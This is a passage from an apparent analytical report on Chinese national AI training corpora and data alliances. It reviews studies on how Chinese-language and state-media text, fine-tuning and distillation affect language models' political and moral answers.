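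Local schemes have similar priorities. The Beijing municipal government's list of datasets in demand, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), opens with robots and world models, AI systems that predict how a physical scene will change. The first entries are for first-person video of hands handling objects, 3D design files, and recordings from robot grippers with depth and force readings. One specifies 99% label accuracy and blurred faces. Shanghai's current digital economy plan, the Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Implementation Plan for the National Pilot Zone for Digital Economy New Development* (2026), begins with a promise to activate the value of data as a factor of production by 2028.

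### Alliances with and without "values" in the name

Institutions that hold text have also formed alliances to pool it. One of the earliest, a Shanghai alliance formed in 2023, released the WanJuan corpus, whose cleaning included a "value alignment" stage. Ma (2026), in *WAIC 2026语料论坛，释放了这样一个信号*, describes a July 2026 forum on corpora as one of the major events at the main venue of Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

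The name of the Mainstream Values Corpus Ecosystem Alliance includes "mainstream values", the official term for Party-endorsed values. *主流价值语料生态联盟召开工作会* (2026), a June report on one of its meetings by the Party's news outlet, People's Daily Online, calls corpora the "fuel" of large models and says that their safety, quality, size and use affect the underlying character of AI. This is Fu and colleagues' mechanism in official language. The report also calls for corpora that are high-quality, compliant and diverse, but these properties would suit a corpus for any purpose. The alliance's name makes its purpose fairly clear, but is weak evidence of what its members put into the data.

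Xinhua, the state news agency, offers an AI agent called *Xinhua Yudian* (新华语典) that answers questions on current affairs. Xinhua's *“新华语典”携手多方共建工业互联网语料底座* (2026) describes the agent as guided by mainstream values and meant for spreading the Party's theories and authoritative news. Xinhua says the agent has customers in all 31 of the mainland's provincial-level regions and draws on a "pure and trustworthy" corpus of more than a trillion characters.

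If that figure is right, official text is less scarce than the size of the regulator-backed corpus suggests. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so a trillion of them come to about 3 terabytes, or 25 times the 120 gigabytes in the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0. But a trillion characters would fill a billion articles of a thousand characters each, and Xinhua would need more than 270 years to write that many at 10,000 a day. The trillion-character corpus presumably includes a great deal of other people's text, or many copies of the same text.

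Xinhua does not make clear whether the corpus changes the underlying model. It says the agent combines the corpus with a list of sensitive words and a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, to reduce invented answers. That description would fit a system that looks up approved passages when someone asks a question. Such a system can give official answers even if its model was trained mostly on English.

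The announcement came at an industrial conference in Shenyang in September 2026, where Xinhua launched a plan to build a shared corpus for factories. Its partners include a mining group, a provincial branch of the bank ICBC, an energy company and the software firm Neusoft. The stated reason for the plan was that companies find it slow and expensive to collect industrial data alone. The same brand therefore covers both a product with values as its stated purpose and a data pool where values hardly matter. Anyone counting "official corpora" as evidence of ideological work would need to separate the two.

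The Chinese Academy of Sciences treats the data as a resource for research. Its documentation centre started a corpus alliance in Beijing in autumn 2026. Guangming Daily's *科研需要AI，AI需要什么* (2026) reports that the launch introduced standards for corpora, a service platform called Aocang (敖仓, after an ancient state granary), and an English-language journal, *Data Express in AI Corpus*. These are tools for preparing and sharing data, and none is specific to Chinese values. The choice of English for the journal also suggests that the project's main aim was not to counter an excess of English.

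A fourth group focuses on language but does not make the argument about Western values. China Science Daily's *国家关键领域语言科技赋能联盟成立* (2026) reports that Donghua University, Peking University, the National Library, the speech-technology company iFlytek and dozens of others founded an alliance for language technology in August. The members plan to build specialist corpora for emergency services, textiles and medicine, and to improve machine translation for less common languages. They also want experts to study how AI affects "national language security". That phrase could cover foreign influence, but the practical work is about terminology and translation.

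### Two arguments for a national corpus

Chinese scholars have argued for a national corpus on both political and practical grounds. In 2024, Li Dong of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences cited ideology and international influence. In 2025, Li Xingteng and colleagues argued that developers lack enough suitable text to keep improving their models.

These arguments imply different collections of text. If the problem is a data bottleneck, translated physics textbooks, clean English text or exercises written by another model would all help. They would do little for Li Dong's purposes, which require text chosen for its outlook. Better exam scores, like those in OpenCSG's experiment, would support the practical case but not the ideological one, which requires evidence that the model answers contested questions differently. The much-quoted 1.3% share of websites is evidence, at most, of a shortage.

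Policymakers benefit from treating the shortage of Chinese-language data and the claim about values as one issue, because a single corpus can then attract money for industry and approval from officials who care about ideology. This makes the claim about values harder for researchers and readers to judge, because the shortage then seems to support it, as it does in Wang and Zhi's article.

Xi Jinping put values on the international agenda in July 2026 when he called for AI's values to be shaped by the "common values of humanity". Xi has used this phrase since 2015 to mean peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom. Chinese officials contrast it with "universal values", which they associate with the West. The list offers little guidance for building a corpus, because few American developers would object to any of the six words. The disagreement is over what democracy and freedom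 require and who decides. Xi's call does, however, go beyond protecting Chinese models against Western values to influencing the values of models everywhere.

### The dispute over exporting data

That wider ambition makes the export of datasets contentious. In the April draft, the National Data Administration encouraged dataset builders to take part in the "global data ecosystem". The final plan, as Yicai printed it, keeps that line and adds a system for moving datasets safely across borders, with mutual recognition of the rules. Some Chinese data is already available abroad because the makers of WanJuan and CCI put much of their data online under open licences.

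Colville and Thibaut, two critics outside China, warn that exported Chinese data spreads official narratives. A developer in a country with little text of its own might train on a free Chinese dataset and unknowingly pass on its account of Xinjiang or Taiwan. The Chinese reply is that English-heavy data also reflects assumptions about politics, religion and the family, and that developers around the world have absorbed them without anyone calling the data propaganda.

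Both sides rely on the idea that a model takes on the outlook of its training text. Someone who accepts this for Chinese data can't consistently dismiss it for English data, so the Chinese reply is a good argument against treating the existing mix as a neutral baseline.

This is a weaker defence of the exported data, because the two kinds of text are produced under different conditions. The English web is lopsided in what it covers, but it includes fierce criticism of Western governments, much of it by their own citizens. Chinese law and censorship remove comparable criticism of the Communist Party before crawlers can collect it, and developers are expected to screen for what remains under the safety standard. Data from the English web at least includes arguments against the majority view, and a developer can give them more weight in training, which is impossible with text that censors have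 deleted.

How much this matters also depends on the dataset. Robot-gripper recordings are unlikely to convey a view of Taiwan, and data of that sort seems to make up most of the official programme's volume. The criticism applies much better to news, textbooks, encyclopedias and WanJuan's thousand or so programmes from state broadcasters. Translated corpora deserve the same scrutiny, since a reader in Bangkok or Hanoi may be unable to tell that a passage began as a Chinese news report. An obvious check would be to trace how much of the Thai or Vietnamese text in WanJuanSiLu, Shanghai AI Laboratory's multilingual series, comes from local websites and how much from Chinese media.

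## What tests show about Chinese text and a model's values

Both sides of the export dispute assume that a model's outlook comes from its training text, and Li Dong goes further and says the corpus decides a model's political stance. A proper test would train the same model on different text, keep everything else fixed and compare the answers. Most studies instead test finished commercial models whose training data is secret. One group has come closer to a proper test by training an open model on additional Chinese text.

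### State media in ordinary Chinese web text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) first looked for official text in training data. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for copies in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open pretraining corpus derived from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if the documents shared so many five-word sequences that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third.

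About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%. That is 12 times as many as the same method found for Chinese Wikipedia. Waight and colleagues also give a ratio of 41 to 1, but 12 to 1 is fairer because the higher figure compares copies anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. The share was higher among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword.

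A count by website gives a much lower figure. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state media sites supply only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, one of the datasets used in CCI4.0. The two results are compatible because only 12% of the matches in CulturaX came from a known government or news site, and the rest came from other sites that had reused the wording. A developer who blocked every state outlet would therefore still train on most of the matching text.

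### What happened when researchers added the text to a model

Waight and colleagues then continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on three kinds of Chinese text. The first was the scripted news. The second was state-controlled but unscripted news, matched to the first by topic and date. The third was a random sample of CulturaX without the state-coordinated documents. Every version then received the same fine-tuning in English.

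The researchers gave 144 prompts about Chinese politics to each version and to the original model, which had received only the fine-tuning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether the new version's answer or the original's was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the added text had no effect, each would win about half the time. The version with only 6,400 scripted articles added to its training won almost 80% of the comparisons in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable to the government, but the effect was weaker.

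After training on 64,000 documents, the versions gave different answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the one trained on ordinary web text both said it was. The version trained on unscripted state news said it was not and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

This is the best available evidence that pretraining text can change a model's political answers and that the change can survive fine-tuning. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same text would have in a normal corpus. The model was trained on the Chinese documents last, and models tend to retain later material better. The English fine-tuning was also general, whereas a company might train its model specifically on political questions. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their procedure resembles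 commercial training. They did repeat the experiment on Llama 3.1, a later model.

The differences between the three kinds of text also matter when planning a corpus. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) describes a similar result from Yang and Roberts, who trained word embeddings on two Chinese encyclopedias. Word embeddings represent each word as numbers, based on the words that appear around it. The embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, which is censored, linked democracy and elections with more negative words than those trained on Chinese Wikipedia did. Both encyclopedias are in Chinese, so the share of Chinese text in a corpus can't predict a result like this.

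More Chinese web text would therefore probably make a model somewhat more favourable to the Chinese government, even if the developer only wanted to improve its Chinese. There is much less reason to think it would give the model the outlook of the classical texts that Fu and colleagues want to add.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese text affects a model mostly when it works in Chinese, commercial models should answer differently in Chinese and English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into a single language, and nine research assistants compared them without knowing which answer came from which prompt. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

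With an AI judge, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. Chinese regulators don't control how American companies fine-tune these models, which makes training data a more likely explanation. The researchers also compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

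Newer models show the same pattern. Ozerov's *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, published by the testing company Vals AI in October 2026, tested Chinese, American and other models on hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. The questions covered facts, opinions and what ought to happen. The models answered in their own words in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Russian or Spanish. Scores ran from −1 for the least pro-China answers to +1 for the most, with mixed answers at 0. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with an official position, favoured government authority or described the government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive. The scale therefore measures distance from a Western political standard, and zero isn't culturally neutral.

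Most models, including American ones, gave more pro-China answers in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. This gap was much larger in the Chinese models. Answers in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, were also slightly more favourable to China than those in Traditional Chinese, which is used mainly in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

The Chinese models sometimes departed from the official line. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it said yes and called the violations "extensively documented". DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did, and they leaned pro-China mostly by endorsing official positions.

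Ozerov also told models that a company in a particular country was using them, and Chinese models generally became less pro-China when that country was the United States. The corpus and fine-tuning were the same in each case, so one sentence of context changed the answers. Training data may contain several political outlooks, and the model may select among them by predicting what its user expects.

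That guess could also explain much of the language gap, since a question in Simplified Chinese suggests a user in mainland China. In Chinese models, regulation and fine-tuning are other possible causes. A company that has to satisfy Chinese regulators has good reason to work hardest on its answers in Chinese, which would widen the gap whatever the corpus contained. In a separate comparison, Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts. That result can't show the cause, because the two models differ in their data, their fine-tuning and the laws their makers must obey.

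### Moral questions give a different picture

Chinese models look much less Chinese in their answers to moral questions. For *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires that thousands of people in the two countries had already answered. One was about moral principles such as care, loyalty and authority, and the other was about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. They measured how closely each model's pattern of high and low ratings matched each person's, with 1 meaning an identical pattern and 0 meaning no relationship.

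All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the second questionnaire, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher, and the gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, also made little difference. Like Americans, the models found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable.

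The first questionnaire is a poor measure because the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people, though the models leaned even further towards the Americans. The second questionnaire separated the two populations as expected, so its result deserves more weight.

This result supports the complaint that Chinese models have absorbed Western values, but it casts doubt on the proposed remedy. If, as Liu Liehong said, most Chinese models already train on data that is at least 60% Chinese, a Chinese majority in the corpus has not been enough to give them Chinese moral views. However, Haslett and colleagues did not know the language mix of the training data for the models they tested, and some of those models are several years old.

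Other studies disagree about which models are closest to Chinese values:

- *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rated power and achievement as less important than ChatGPT and Gemini did. It attributes this to Chinese training data but does not test that explanation.
- *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that Chinese models matched American culture better than American models did, in either language.
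- *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) tested four models on twelve Chinese social values. Mistral, a French model, supported most of them more strongly than the others, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 gave the least support.

These results are so inconsistent that the choice of questionnaire probably matters as much as the choice of model. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) also reports that the same model can resolve a dilemma differently depending on the language.

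*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) argues that values more plausibly enter during fine-tuning, because the web is too large for developers to have manipulated it much. But a corpus can lean one way without manipulation if more people of one outlook wrote the text. Experiments that use fine-tuning to change a model's values are better evidence for its role.

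### Teaching values through fine-tuning

*C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of Chinese value rules formerly called CVC. The latest version contains 257,609 short rules of behaviour, sorted under the 12 core socialist values and 50 narrower ones. More than a quarter of the candidate rules came from two English-language collections, which a Chinese model filtered for compatibility with the official values.

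To test the rules, the team wrote 170 scenarios on subjects where C-VARC and the English collections disagree. Each scenario offered one action based on a C-VARC rule, one on an English-language rule, and one distractor. The table gives the percentage of choices that followed C-VARC, averaged here by the models' country of origin.

| Theme | Three Chinese models | Four American models | Five Chinese annotators |
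|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Suicide | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| Firearms | 91% | 83% | 98% |
| Prejudice | 91% | 79% | 80% |
| Surrogacy | 89% | 59% | 96% |
| Politics | 84% | 37% | 86% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the seven models together chose the C-VARC option at least 72.0% of the time on every theme except politics, and that every annotator did so at least 87.5% of the time overall. The two figures are not directly comparable because only the second includes politics. Both measure agreement with C-VARC's own rules, and five annotators can't represent China. The models differ mostly on politics and surrogacy, and hardly at all on drugs or suicide. These results can't isolate the effect of pretraining text, because the models also differ in their fine-tuning.

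The team also fine-tuned two small models, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen3, on 5,000 questions with answers written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Llama's score on a Chinese moral test rose from 62.9% to 66.0% when C-VARC's rules guided the questions, but fell to 53.1% when the questions came from abstract value labels alone. Qwen3 improved with both sets. A few thousand examples can therefore shift a model's moral answers, though not always in the intended direction.

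Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Alignment*, built their model, VC-LLM, from a version of Llama 3 with extra Chinese training. They continued its pretraining on 33.7 gigabytes of official news, government documents and books, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn largely from official sources. Finally, they added 64,238 answers from a larger Qwen model, which they had instructed to keep to the Chinese position. VC-LLM appears to be the model that *CMV-LLM* describes, since the two share a repository name.

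The tests covered sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for agreement with China's mainstream values, with 3 for a neutral answer and 0 for a non-answer.

| Model | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.86 | 2.10 |
| VC-LLM before the last stage | 3.72 | 2.06 |
| VC-LLM after the last stage | 4.80 | 4.59 |
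| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.21 | 3.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after the last stage alone | 4.86 | 4.87 |

After pretraining on 33.7 gigabytes of official text and a first round of fine-tuning, VC-LLM's English answers were about as far from the official line as GPT-4o's. The last training stage brought them close to the maximum score. It did the same for Qwen2.5-7B, which had none of the extra pretraining. For a developer who wants a model to state official positions, fine-tuning on suitable answers looks far more efficient than building a larger corpus. However, Gao and colleagues did not test the pretraining separately, so its contribution is unknown.

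InternLM2.5, from the laboratory that made WanJuan, had the lowest scores of any model in the comparison, at 1.59 in Chinese and 1.51 in English. It may not have opposed the official line, since refusals and evasive answers would also have lowered its average.

### Values copied from another model

The last stage of VC-LLM's training was a form of distillation, in which a model is trained on a stronger model's answers. The trained model learns facts and reasoning from those answers, and also which acts they condemn and which objections they include or leave out. Training on another model's answers led VC-LLM to give the official positions in both languages.

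Distillation could also pass American values to Chinese models, even through answers written in Chinese. Haslett and colleagues suggest it as one reason Chinese models answer moral questions as Americans do, citing OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained on the output of GPT models. They present this as speculation, along with two other possible reasons, English-heavy training data and fine-tuning that stresses harmlessness.

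The effect of distillation would depend on the questions, since answers about algebra or code probably carry fewer moral judgements than advice about families. The American model's answers in Chinese may also contain some of the official phrasing that Waight and colleagues found, so distillation could pass Chinese state media's framing through the American model to a Chinese one.

### The missing experiment

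A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains otherwise identical models on different proportions of Chinese and English and then measures their values. It also found no such study using WanJuan or CCI. Waight and colleagues explain that they added text to an existing model because training many large models from scratch on different mixes costs too much.

A smaller test of how Chinese text affects a model's values looks affordable. OpenCSG and the CCI3.0-HQ team have already trained small models to test their filters, and either could have tested those models' values too.

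A good experiment would keep the model's design and the number of training tokens fixed while raising the Chinese share from, say, 10% to 50% and 80%. At each level, one version would be trained on text originally written in Chinese and another on English text translated into Chinese. If only the original Chinese text moved the models towards Chinese answers, the origin of the text would matter more than its language, as Fu and colleagues argue. Further versions could use WanJuan or CCI, with and without passages copied from state media.

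The researchers would need to test every model before and after identical fine-tuning, in both languages, and on political and moral questions separately. They would also need to train each version several times, because chance differences between training runs could otherwise look like an effect of the corpus. Models this small often give erratic answers to open questions, so comparing the probabilities they assign to opposing statements would be more reliable.
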